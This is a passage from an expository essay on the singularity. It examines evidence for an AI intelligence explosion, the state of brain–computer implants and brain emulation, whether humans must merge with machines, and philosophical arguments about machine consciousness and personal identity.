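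Companies' own figures measure activity more often than results. Li and colleagues cite a September 2026 report in which OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays of AI agent running time for every human workday in its research organization. An agent that spends all day on a failed idea adds as much to that total as one that makes a discovery. OpenAI also noted that its researchers had gained more computing power over the period and that human direction was still important.

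No company has shown the self-improvement loop running without human help. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Automating AI Research* that he did not expect a model to train its own successor from start to finish that year. He thought it could happen within a year or two, probably first with a model much less advanced than the leading ones.

### The claim that there is no evidence

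In late 2025, Mohamed El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that sixty years after Good's paper, there were "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion on record. In every experiment designed to test for one, he wrote, the system had improved modestly for a cycle or two and then levelled off. People had conceived all the major new designs and still chose the goals and the data.

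El Louadi is still right if "evidence" means an observed runaway, but much of his statistical case does not hold up. One of his graphs shows the error of AI models falling smoothly, with no sign of acceleration. He did not measure those errors but calculated them from the growth in computing power, using a scaling law, a formula that relates computing power to error. The line therefore could not have shown a break even if one had occurred. Epoch AI found a speed-up on some measures of what models can do.

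He also compared spending with results. Annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so the gains have to shrink as models approach the top.

His better point is that in an explosion each improvement should take less human effort and computing power, whereas companies keep buying more of both. Rising budgets make it hard to tell how much of the recent speed-up AI itself has produced, though they don't prove that returns are falling, since companies also invest more when returns are good. OpenAI's figures show AI taking part in the research, but there is little direct evidence for the most important step in Good's argument, that each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

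### Telling a fast exponential from a runaway

Neither a high growth rate nor a rising one is a sign of an explosion. Something that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the third is growing faster than any exponential, but if the pattern continued, it would still not reach infinity at any finite date. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion.

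Even the simpler task of telling steady progress from accelerating progress can take most of the time available. Li and colleagues imagined an observer who sees each improvement as it arrives, knows the original pace, and knows how strongly progress would speed up if it were accelerating. They asked how long she would have to watch to keep her chance of error in either direction to 5 per cent. The table uses the September 2026 estimates of the feedback and a starting pace equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months.

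| Effect of each improvement on capability | Improvements she must see | Average time before she can decide | Average time left before the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| Adds 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubles it | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Multiplies it by ten | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

An observer gets a useful warning if progress consists of many small steps, but if it comes in a few large jumps, the warning arrives when the explosion is nearly over. Li and colleagues offer these figures to illustrate the mathematics, not as forecasts. Real observers would do worse because they see only published papers and finished products. If an observer does not know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of observations is enough to detect the acceleration in every case.

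The generation time is a better measure to watch. If it keeps falling as AI takes over more of the work, a runaway remains possible. If it settles at a few months, growth may be extremely fast but will not reach infinity. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report generation times for both pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and the later stage, when it learns from rewards.

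## Connecting brains to computers: what merging would take

An intelligence explosion could happen entirely in software, but Kurzweil's merger requires a link between brains and computers that can both read brain activity and send back signals the brain can use. The table lists the proposed routes, from the loosest connection to the closest.

| Route | What it must read | What it must write | What does not yet exist |
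|---|---|---|---|
| External tools | Speech, typing, gestures | Words, pictures and sounds, through the senses | Nothing |
| Implanted electrodes | Signals from hundreds or thousands of neurons | Electrical pulses that mean something to the brain | A way to write anything as complex as an idea |
| Nanobots | Activity across the neocortex | Precisely placed and timed signals to vast numbers of neurons | The robots |
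| Gradual replacement | Everything each neuron receives, sends and learns | The same signals, to the same neighbours | An artificial neuron that can take over a living one's connections |
| Mind uploading | The structure and behaviour of the whole brain | A working copy in a computer | A way to work out how a mapped brain behaves |

### Teams of people and machines

People already think with computers by looking at screens and typing. Vinge hoped that chess tournaments open to human–computer teams would encourage research on intelligence amplification, much as admitting computers to tournaments had encouraged research on AI.

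Chess players tried the idea five years later, in 1998, when Garry Kasparov, the world's strongest player, met Veselin Topalov in a match where each could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. He later wrote that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. In 2005 the website Playchess held a tournament for any combination of people and programs. Two American amateurs with three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers, because the amateurs were better at deciding what to ask their programs.

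The advantage of such teams faded as the programs improved. Overruling a modern chess program is usually a mistake, even for a grandmaster. In correspondence chess, where the rules allow computer help, almost all games between top players end in draws.

Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues at MIT combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, human–AI teams did better than people alone but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. In another on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. Teams tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. They also did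 better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

These experiments used AI systems much weaker than today's. If the pattern holds, stronger AI will make it harder for a human partner to add anything. The hotel-review team failed because people did not know when to trust the AI over themselves. A faster connection between person and machine would not help them decide, though a believer in the merger could blame the slow connection for the failure.

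### What implants can read

Brain–computer interfaces bypass the hands and voice. The best-known one comes from Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. A surgeon removes a disc of skull, and a robot inserts 64 threads thinner than a hair into the brain. Electrodes along the threads detect electrical signals from nearby neurons, and a coin-sized unit sends the data to a computer or phone.

In *The Merge*, Vance describes the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in an accident in 2016. For eight years he controlled a computer with a stick held in his mouth. In January 2024 he received threads in his motor cortex, the region that controls voluntary movement. When he tries to move, software matches the activity there to a direction and moves a cursor in that direction. He can now browse the web, send messages and play chess without the stick.

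The software does not read thoughts in general. Engineers have to train it on examples where they already know what movement the user intended. The same method can restore speech, because speaking is also a movement, of the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. Three peer-reviewed studies of people who could no longer speak intelligibly show how far it has come:

- Willett and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, decoded attempted speech at 62 words per minute from a woman with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, about one word in four was wrong.
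- Metzger and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control*, reached 78 words per minute with a stroke survivor. Their electrodes lay on the surface of the brain. The error rate was similar, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words.
- Card and colleagues (2024), in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, got 97.5 per cent of words right over eight months with a man who had ALS. He used the system for conversation at about 32 words per minute.

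Some of this accuracy comes from language models, which choose the most likely words when the brain signals are unclear. They make the devices far more useful, but part of each sentence comes from the statistics of English rather than from the user's neurons.

Implants can also let people control machines. *Reach and grasp by people with tetraplegia using a neurally controlled robotic arm* (Hochberg et al., 2012) reported that a woman drank coffee by steering a robotic arm, almost 15 years after a stroke paralysed her.

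### What implants can write

Sending signals into the brain is much less advanced than reading them. In *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control*, Flesher and colleagues (2021) used one set of electrodes to read a paralysed man's intended movements and another to stimulate the brain region that senses touch. When he could feel the robotic hand make contact, his typical time to pick up and move an object fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2.

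The German company CorTec has used the same implant to stimulate a stroke patient's brain to help recovery and to let the patient control a computer. In *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, Alexander quotes CorTec's chief executive as saying that this was, to the company's knowledge, the first such case in the world. However, the stimulation was a treatment and conveyed no information to the patient.

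A sensation of touch is simple to write into the brain because the brain contains a map of the body. Stimulating the part of the map for the index finger produces a feeling in that finger. Nobody has found a comparable map for facts or ideas, which seem to depend on patterns across many neurons that differ from person to person. An engineer trying to write a theorem into somebody's memory would not know which neurons to stimulate.

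### The trials in late 2026

No company can yet sell a brain implant of this kind in the United States. Forlini (2026), in *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain*, counted about 26 people with Neuralink's device, up from seven a year earlier, and 15 with a device from its rival Synchron, up from ten. A few days later Neuralink said that more than 30 people had its implant and that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the late-stage study used to support an application to sell a device. According to Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, people with ALS may be eligible, but the company has not said how many people will take part or how long the trial will last. Chad Bouton, who runs another company in the field, told Forlini that an approval might come in three or four years.

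China has moved faster, and in March 2026 its regulator approved NEO, a coin-sized implant that became the first of its kind on any market. Isaacs-Thomas's *In a First, China Approves Brain Implant for Commercial Use* (2026) explains that NEO's electrodes rest on the dura, the brain's tough outer membrane, and control a robotic glove. The implant is for people with a spinal injury in the neck who can still move their upper arms. One patient used it at home for nine months to eat, drink and move objects. The trial covered 32 cases, according to Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026).

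The safer of these designs record less detail. Synchron threads a stent, a small mesh tube, through the jugular vein to a blood vessel in the brain, which avoids opening the skull. Semafor's *The brain-computer interface race is on, with AI speeding up developments* notes that the stent picks up fewer signals and so gives patients less control. Electrodes placed among the neurons pick up clearer signals, but they can damage tissue, and scarring may weaken the signals over time. Some of Arbaugh's threads slipped out of his brain in the weeks after surgery, and Neuralink had to adjust its software to compensate.

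### Restoring an ability and raising intelligence

All these trials are meant to restore abilities lost to injury or disease. The implant lets Arbaugh play chess on a computer again, but it does not make him a better player. A healthy person would gain little from a device that moves a cursor more slowly than a hand does.

Sumner Norman, a co-founder of the start-up Merge Labs, argues that restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum", because devices that restore a function today can later create new ones. This is plausible for the hardware, since the same electrode can work whether or not its user is paralysed, and better surgery for patients would also be better for everyone else. It is harder to know what signals to write to the brain. An engineer restoring speech has a healthy example to copy and can check the output against the words the patient intended, but nobody has an example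 of a brain with an extra layer of neocortex.

The closest result to a gain in mental ability comes from memory research. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Hampson and colleagues (2018) studied people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in place for their treatment. They recorded from the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, and then stimulated it with patterns modelled on the activity that had preceded correct answers. Performance on memory tests with pictures improved by about 35 per cent. Many people with epilepsy have poor memories, so the study may show partial repair rather than enhancement. The stimulation strengthened the patients' own memories without adding any from outside.

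### The bandwidth arithmetic

Advocates of implants often speak of raising the bandwidth between people and computers, meaning the amount of information that passes between them each second. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Vinge wrote in 1993 that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who otherwise had to pick items from menus. He thought a connection to the optic nerve might carry about 1 million bits per second.

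Words per minute can be converted into bits per second. A computer typically stores a character of English in eight bits, but much of any text is predictable from what came before. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that each character carries only about one bit of new information. If a word is five characters, as typing tests assume, *w* words per minute come to 5*w*/60 bits per second.

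| Channel | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant that decodes imagined handwriting | 18 | 1.5 |
| Speech implant in daily conversation (Card) | 32 | 2.7 |
| Average typist | 52 | 4.3 |
| Speech implant (Willett) | 62 | 5.2 |
| Speech implant (Metzger) | 78 | 6.5 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 | 13 |
| Silent reading | 240 | 20 |

The handwriting figure comes from an earlier study by Willett's group (2021), and the typing speed comes from a 2018 study of 168,000 volunteers. The rates in the table are not adjusted for errors, and adjusting them would considerably lower the two fastest implant rates. Even so, the fastest speech implants are now faster than the average typist and about half as fast as ordinary conversation.

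Vinge probably did not allow for the predictability of English in his figure of 100 bits per second, which is why it looks far out of reach in this table. At eight bits per character, it is 150 words per minute, roughly the speed of speech.

Cursor tests use a different measure. The user clicks on one highlighted square after another in a grid, and the score assumes that every square is equally likely to be the next target. Live in the Future, a technology website, reports that Arbaugh set a record of 4.6 bits per second on his first day and reached 8 within three months. If a 32-key keyboard is scored the same way, each keystroke is worth five bits, and an average typist produces about 22 bits per second. Arbaugh's 8 bits per second is a little over a third of that. The same website put the bandwidth demonstrated by another company, Paradromics, at 25 times Neuralink's, but Paradromics had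 no implants in people then.

Neuralink's device has 1,024 electrodes. If each takes 20,000 readings a second, at ten bits a reading, the raw signal is about 200 million bits per second. From this, the software extracts roughly eight bits per second of information about what the user wants. The radio link out of the skull is not what limits that rate. More electrodes should give clearer signals, but they help only as long as the user has more to express.

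In *The unbearable slowness of being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimated the information rate of many activities, including typing, playing video games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The rate was usually around ten bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion. Zheng and Meister argue that people never have much more than ten bits per second to express, so they expect that a brain implant would carry a healthy person's intentions no faster than speech does.

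Their figure measures behavior, so it may understate what goes on in people's heads. A person can picture a face in a moment but needs minutes to describe it, and an implant might some day read the picture directly. Isaacs-Thomas mentions researchers who used AI to reconstruct film footage from the brain activity of mice watching it. Decoding something the brain creates is harder than decoding what the eyes take in, because there is no original film to compare it with.

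The numbers are even less favourable for sending information into the brain. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch et al., 2006) estimates that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits per second, ten times Vinge's figure. Reading takes in only about 20 bits per second of text through this channel. A faster connection to the optic nerve would not help people read faster, because the limit lies further inside the brain.

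Vinge recognised part of this difficulty. He wrote that adding a new high-bandwidth path in the brain would be far harder than using an existing one, and that sticking a grid of receivers into a brain "certainly won't do it". He suggested starting with animal embryos and putting the grid in place while the brain was forming, so that the brain could organise itself around it. This might work, but it would not help adults who hope to merge.

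### Ultrasound, nanoparticles and nanobots

Several companies are looking for ways to reach more of the brain without pushing wires into it. One of them, Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded in a personal capacity, announced $252 million in funding in January 2026. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* describes Merge Labs' plan to detect the activity of neurons with ultrasound, which can pass through many centimetres of brain. The company also wants to make that activity easier to detect by putting proteins into the neurons.

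Norman says ultrasound can resolve details about a tenth of a millimetre across. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains roughly 16,000 neurons, so a cube a tenth of a millimetre across contains about 16, and ultrasound at that resolution would blend their signals. The proteins might sharpen the signal, but they would probably have to reach the neurons by gene therapy, and no existing therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Alex Blania, another co-founder, expects the work to take "many years".

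In September 2026, Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a California start-up with a different method. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, explains that users would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. A cap containing magnetic coils would then use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Subsense has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice. The cap it displayed was a non-working mock-up.

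These particles are far simpler than the nanobots that Kurzweil predicts for the 2030s. A particle responds to an external magnetic field, whereas a nanobot would have to travel through the bloodstream, reach the right location, sense nearby neurons, stimulate them and communicate with a computer. It would also need power and would have to avoid attack by the immune system.

The size of the robot is a serious obstacle. The narrowest blood vessels in the brain are less than ten microns wide. In 2025, researchers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan described programmable robots that can sense, compute and swim on their own, but they measure about 200 by 300 by 50 microns, far too large for a capillary. They also run on light, which does not reach the inside of the brain.

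The amount of data would be another problem. The human cerebral cortex, most of which is neocortex, has about 16 billion neurons. Reading each one 200 times a second, at one bit per reading, would produce 3.2 trillion bits per second, as much as 3,200 fast home Internet connections can carry. Most neurons fire about once a second or less, so compression could greatly reduce the amount of data. Nanobots could instead read only a sample of the neurons.

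Distance adds a delay that compression can't remove. A signal through optical fibre takes about ten milliseconds to travel to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away and back, even if the computer answers instantly. Neighbouring neurons exchange signals in a few milliseconds. A computer in the cloud could therefore contribute to slow deliberation, but one that acted as another layer of cortex in the brain's fastest circuits would need to be in or near the head.

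### Replacing neurons one at a time

Gradual replacement would avoid the long-distance link by turning the brain into electronics. In Moravec's version, from *Mind Children*, a robot surgeon operates on a patient who is awake throughout. The surgeon measures a thin layer of brain tissue and builds a computer simulation of it. When the simulation behaves just like the original, the surgeon connects it to the rest of the brain, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer.

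A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so replacing one every second would take more than 2,700 years. To finish within ten years, the surgeon would have to replace about 270 a second. Because the brain has at least 10^14 synapses, the surgeon would also have to reconnect more than 300,000 of them every second without disturbing the patient's thoughts.

Replacing neurons quickly may be easier than building a working replacement, since machines could work on many areas of the brain at once. Nobody has built an artificial neuron that can take over all the connections of a living neuron in a human brain. Such a neuron would have to receive thousands of inputs, some of them chemical, send the right signals in response, and strengthen or weaken its connections as the person learned.

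Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a design that adds living neurons to the brain. Technicians would grow the neurons outside the body and lay them on the surface of the cortex, where they would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read the new neurons' activity, and light would stimulate them. Using neurons to make the connections is sensible because they do this much better than wires. But a patent is not evidence that a device works in people, and this design would not replace any of the brain's existing neurons.

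### How close uploading is

Mind uploading requires a full description of a brain and a computer that can run it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes simulation, which reproduces the brain's outputs by any means, from emulation, which reproduces them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on a person's diary might imitate their style well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would recall the event or report having no memory of it.

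Researchers have to record the brain's activity, map its structure and combine the two in a working model. Recording requires a living brain. Mapping at the level of individual connections requires a dead one, because technicians cut the tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice through an electron microscope. This is how things stood in September 2025:

| Animal | Most complete map of connections | What models could do |
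|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | About ten complete nervous systems | Reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | Whole adult brain | Predict the responses of circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | Predict activity in circuits that control the eyes |
| Mouse | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | Represent pieces of cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
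| Human | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.00007% of the brain | Run networks near human scale, with simplified neurons |

The human sample would have to be about 1.4 million times larger to cover a whole brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons for tracing errors. The simulations near human scale tested computing power and did not copy any real person's connections. Zanichelli and colleagues rated the existing models on ten features, such as cell types and learning, and none scored highly on all of them.

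The cost of mapping a neuron is falling quickly, from about $16,500 in the original roundworm project to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. The best compression methods might reduce this by a factor of up to 128, to about 16 to 22 million terabytes. If costs fell another thousandfold, a government or a large company could afford the project.

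Even with enough money to map a brain, researchers would still have to work out how it functions. A map shows which neurons connect, but little about how strongly they affect one another, which chemicals they use or how they change with experience. Researchers could fill in these details by recording every neuron in the same living brain, but they have never recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once. They have reached about 80 per cent in zebrafish larvae and 50 per cent in roundworms. In mice they can record about a million neurons, roughly 1 per cent of the brain, and physical limits may prevent complete recordings in any large brain.

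Zanichelli and colleagues recommend studying small animals in full detail to learn the rules by which a neuron's structure determines its behaviour. Researchers could then apply those rules to a map of a larger brain. The strategy depends on finding such rules and knowing which details matter. Nobody yet knows whether a faithful emulation must include hormones, individual proteins or the brain's many cells that are not neurons.

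Current methods of mapping a brain destroy it, so uploading with them could not join a living person to a machine. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) lists uploading, freezing brains and transplanting heads as possible ways to continue after death. Whether an uploaded copy would be the same person is a separate philosophical question.

### Must people merge to keep up?

Musk gave the best-known reason for connecting brains to computers in 2017, when he argued that people would have to do it to keep up with AI or risk becoming "effectively useless, or like a pet". Kurzweil has a similar aim. "We can actually speed up the brain itself," he said in *Robot cage fights and snorting nanoparticles* (Oreskovic, 2026). He also complained of losing his smartphone and said he wanted to get it inside the mind.

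The main objection to merging is that the brain would limit how fast a merged mind could work. An implant could shorten the time a person spends typing and reading, but not the time spent thinking. An AI that could do a whole project alone would not have to wait for a person, so a company that wanted the work done quickly would leave the person out.

Kurzweil can answer that the machine part of the mind will keep growing until it does nearly all the thinking. The combined mind would then be fast only when the machine part did not wait for the brain. In that case, the brain would learn of decisions after the machine had made them, and it is hard to see how the person would have kept up. Teams of chess players and programs have already faced this choice, and the strongest policy is usually to let the program choose the move.

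Only gradual replacement and uploading avoid the objection, because they leave no slow biological part. An emulation on faster hardware could think faster than any brain. Musk's argument therefore depends on the two routes that are furthest from working, and both are very different from the implants his company makes. AI is improving within months, while people in the implant industry told Forlini that they expect merging minds with machines to take decades. Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, thinks advanced implants will come "sooner than a lot of people are expecting", but they would have to come far sooner to keep up with AI.

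Supporters of a merger can reply that speed was never the goal. Altman wrote in a 2017 blog post, also called *The Merge*, that two species competing for dominance would come into conflict, and that people should want to be on the same team as the machines. He counted a close friendship with a chatbot as a possible form of merger. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the company's mission as increasing "human ability, agency, and experience", not as winning a race.

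Staying in control does not require much bandwidth. Ten bits are enough to choose one plan out of 1,024, and the owner of a large company can direct thousands of employees with a few sentences a day. A screen would therefore serve almost as well as an implant for giving orders. But a person has to understand the plans to choose well, and an implant that carries messages faster does not improve understanding.

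Closer connections could even weaken control. OpenAI expects AI to interpret users' intentions from "limited and noisy signals", so software would fill in much of what the user meant. Angle imagines an implant that detects what a hungry person wants to eat and works out what to do next, perhaps ordering the food. This might be convenient, but it would be hard to tell whether the person or the software made the choice. The legal scholar Nita Farahany warns that companies could learn which products people want before they know it themselves. A company with that knowledge and a device that could also write to the brain would have far more influence over its customers than any advertiser has now.

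The case for sharing in experience is stronger. Blania says that such a device would make advanced AI meaningful to people because it "widens our own experience of the world and the universe". Someone who wanted a new sense, or a direct feeling for higher mathematics, would not care that a machine could think faster, just as people still enjoy chess although they can't beat a program. This is a reason to want a merger, but it doesn't show that people need one to avoid being left behind. Widening experience in this way also depends almost entirely on writing to the brain, and today's implants mostly produce simple touches, sounds and flashes of light.

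## Whether a merged mind would be conscious and the same person

A person who merges with a machine to widen their experience can enjoy the result only if they survive the merger and are still conscious. A machine might be intelligent without being conscious, that is, without having experiences such as the look of red or the pain of a headache. It might also be conscious without being the person who chose to merge. Machine intelligence, machine consciousness and personal survival are therefore separate questions, and evidence about one may be of little use in answering the others.

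The philosopher John Searle and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose each made a well-known argument that there are limits to what computers can do or be. Vinge wrote that if either was right, the Singularity might never happen. In that case, he expected hardware to stop improving early in the 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it.

### Searle's Chinese room

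In 1980 Searle imagined himself in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the rules he passes back good answers, although he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. His target was "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer really understands language. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives his reasoning in three steps:

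1. If strong AI is true, there is a program that makes any system running it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle thought that some machines can think, because he regarded the brain as a machine. But he thought that running a program was not enough for understanding, and he later extended this conclusion to consciousness.

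Many critics answer that Searle is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and walk outdoors, and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger.

A better answer is that running the program might create a second mind besides Searle's. The philosopher David Cole suggested asking the room, in Chinese, how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers would not describe Searle. The same program might also answer questions in Korean, and those answers might show different memories and no knowledge of Chinese. Searle's failure to understand Chinese therefore does not prove that no other mind in the room understands it. This defeats his proof but gives no reason to think a second mind exists.

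Other critics proposed a program that copies every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined running that program with water pipes and valves, and found it obvious that the pipes would understand nothing. Kurzweil replied that similar reasoning would rule out human understanding, since brains work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves. We know that brains understand, even though that seems strange too, so the strangeness of pipes understanding Chinese is only weak evidence that they couldn't.

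### Penrose's argument from Gödel

Penrose's argument is about ability as well as consciousness. It rests on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer could apply mechanically. If such a system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, and can handle basic arithmetic, then there is a true statement that it cannot prove. Logicians call this its Gödel sentence. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and a later book, Penrose developed an argument that the philosopher J. R. Lucas had made in 1961:

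1. Suppose that a formal system *F* captures all the mathematics that a human mathematician can see to be true.
2. The mathematician can see that *F* is consistent.
3. If *F* is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but *F* cannot prove it.
4. So the mathematician can see a truth that *F* cannot prove, which contradicts the starting assumption.

Penrose concluded that no program can reproduce human mathematical understanding, and he looked for its source in physics that nobody has yet worked out.

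The weak point is the claim that the mathematician can see that *F* is consistent. Gödel's proof establishes only that *if* *F* is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and *F* can prove this conditional statement too. But *F* cannot prove its own consistency. A person may be no more able to tell whether a system describing their own mind is consistent, because it would be far too long and complicated to check. Mathematicians also make mistakes. Gottlob Frege spent years building a system of logic that he believed was sound, but Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

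### What the abilities of current AI settle

Searle assumed that the Chinese room gives perfect answers, so no AI system can refute him by performing well. Penrose's argument is more open to refutation because it implies that people can do something computers cannot. AI's rapid progress in mathematics does not strictly refute him, since his argument allows that a formal system can produce proofs from standard axioms. But human mathematicians nearly always work from the same axioms, so if they have an ability that computers lack, mathematical research seems to need little of it.

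Performance is good evidence of intelligence, at least if intelligence means solving problems, and by that measure a non-biological system can be intelligent. Performance is much weaker evidence of consciousness. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings, so they would produce such descriptions whether or not they felt anything.

Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) shows that experts still disagree about AI consciousness. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, sees growing evidence of sophisticated thinking in AI, and potentially of consciousness. He expects many researchers to regard AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says that "AIs are not conscious" and that they must stay that way for humanity to flourish.

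A Singularity of capability does not depend on whether machines are conscious. Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that design better machines, and a design works equally well whether or not its designer felt anything. Vinge therefore had no need to count Searle's Chinese room argument as an obstacle, because a machine could do the research without understanding it. Penrose's argument would be an obstacle if it were sound, because it implies a limit on what computers can do.

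If a merger is meant to let a person survive, the merged mind must be conscious. Kurzweil expects the electronic part to become almost all of the mind. If electronics cannot have experiences, the person's conscious life would continue only in the small biological part, and replacing that part too would end it. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls the result a "zombie", a being that behaves like the original person but has no inner life.

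### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Moravec told the story of the robot surgeon partly to argue that this would not happen. Before losing each layer of tissue for good, the patient can press a button to switch between the tissue and its simulation, and check whether anything feels different.

Philosophers usually discuss a simpler version in which chips replace neurons one by one, each chip taking in and sending out the same signals as the neuron it replaces. Zenon Pylyshyn wrote that Searle's view seemed to imply that you would go on talking exactly as before but would "eventually stop meaning anything by it".

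In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that experience, including its felt qualities ("qualia"), would survive the change. He defends the principle that any two systems have the same experiences if their functional organisation is the same in fine enough detail. Functional organisation is the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, whatever they are made of. In a brain, the interactions between neurons are probably detailed enough.

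He begins by supposing the opposite, that a silicon copy of his brain, called Robot, would have no experiences. He then imagines a series of brains between his own and Robot's, each with a few more chips than the last. Consciousness must disappear somewhere along the series, and it can do so in two ways.

If a brain's neurons were replaced one by one with chips, consciousness might vanish at a single step. Replacing one neuron would then end a whole field of experience, and switching between that neuron and its chip could turn the experience on and off. Chalmers finds this very implausible because the known fundamental laws of nature contain no such sudden jumps.

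Otherwise, experience fades gradually. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway along the series, watching a basketball game. Joe's brain has the same organisation as Chalmers's, so he exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He is conscious, rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers thinks it much more likely that Joe's experience never faded, in which case Robot is conscious too.

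In Searle's earlier version of the same operation, the patient gradually goes blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers answers that nothing in this brain could produce the patient's horror, because the remaining neurons work exactly as they did before and Searle would be unlikely to attribute the new thought to the chips.

Another objection is that people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients with brain damage are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works perfectly. This is a fair distinction, but all the evidence that rational people know their own experience comes from people with ordinary brains. Anyone who thinks that Robot talks about bright red while experiencing nothing already accepts that silicon can produce false reports of experience,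 and so has little reason to trust Joe's reports, which silicon partly produces.

Chalmers also argues against the possibility that the chips would preserve experience but change its character, so that red things looked blue. If replacing some tenth of the brain made a noticeable difference of this kind, a surgeon could install the silicon circuit beside the living one, with a switch between them like Moravec's button. Each flip would make an apple that had looked red to the patient look blue, or the reverse, yet the patient, watching closely, would notice nothing. Chalmers adds that if such unnoticed changes were possible, they might already be happening to everyone, because the molecules in our brains change constantly.

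In *Let's Dance!*, Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima say this second argument equivocates. It is certainly ambiguous, because a change in experience is not the same as an experience of change. To notice that the apple has turned blue, the patient must compare it with a memory of how it looked, and the switch might also alter how the memory seems.

Chalmers's arguments make one view more plausible than its rivals, and he doesn't claim that they prove it. The arguments also apply if tiny people, rather than chips, replace the neurons and then take over one another's jobs until one person does everything with the help of written records. That system is nearly Searle's Chinese room, and Chalmers accepts that it would be conscious as a whole, which some people will take as a reason to reject his arguments.

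The arguments have two further limits when applied to the merger. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle could be true even if only materials like neurons can have the required organisation, in which case every silicon brain would fail to copy it. The principle also covers only replacements that leave the organisation unchanged. Kurzweil wants to expand the mind a millionfold, which would change its organisation enormously, and arguments about exact copies cannot show what that would feel like.

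### The pattern and its copy

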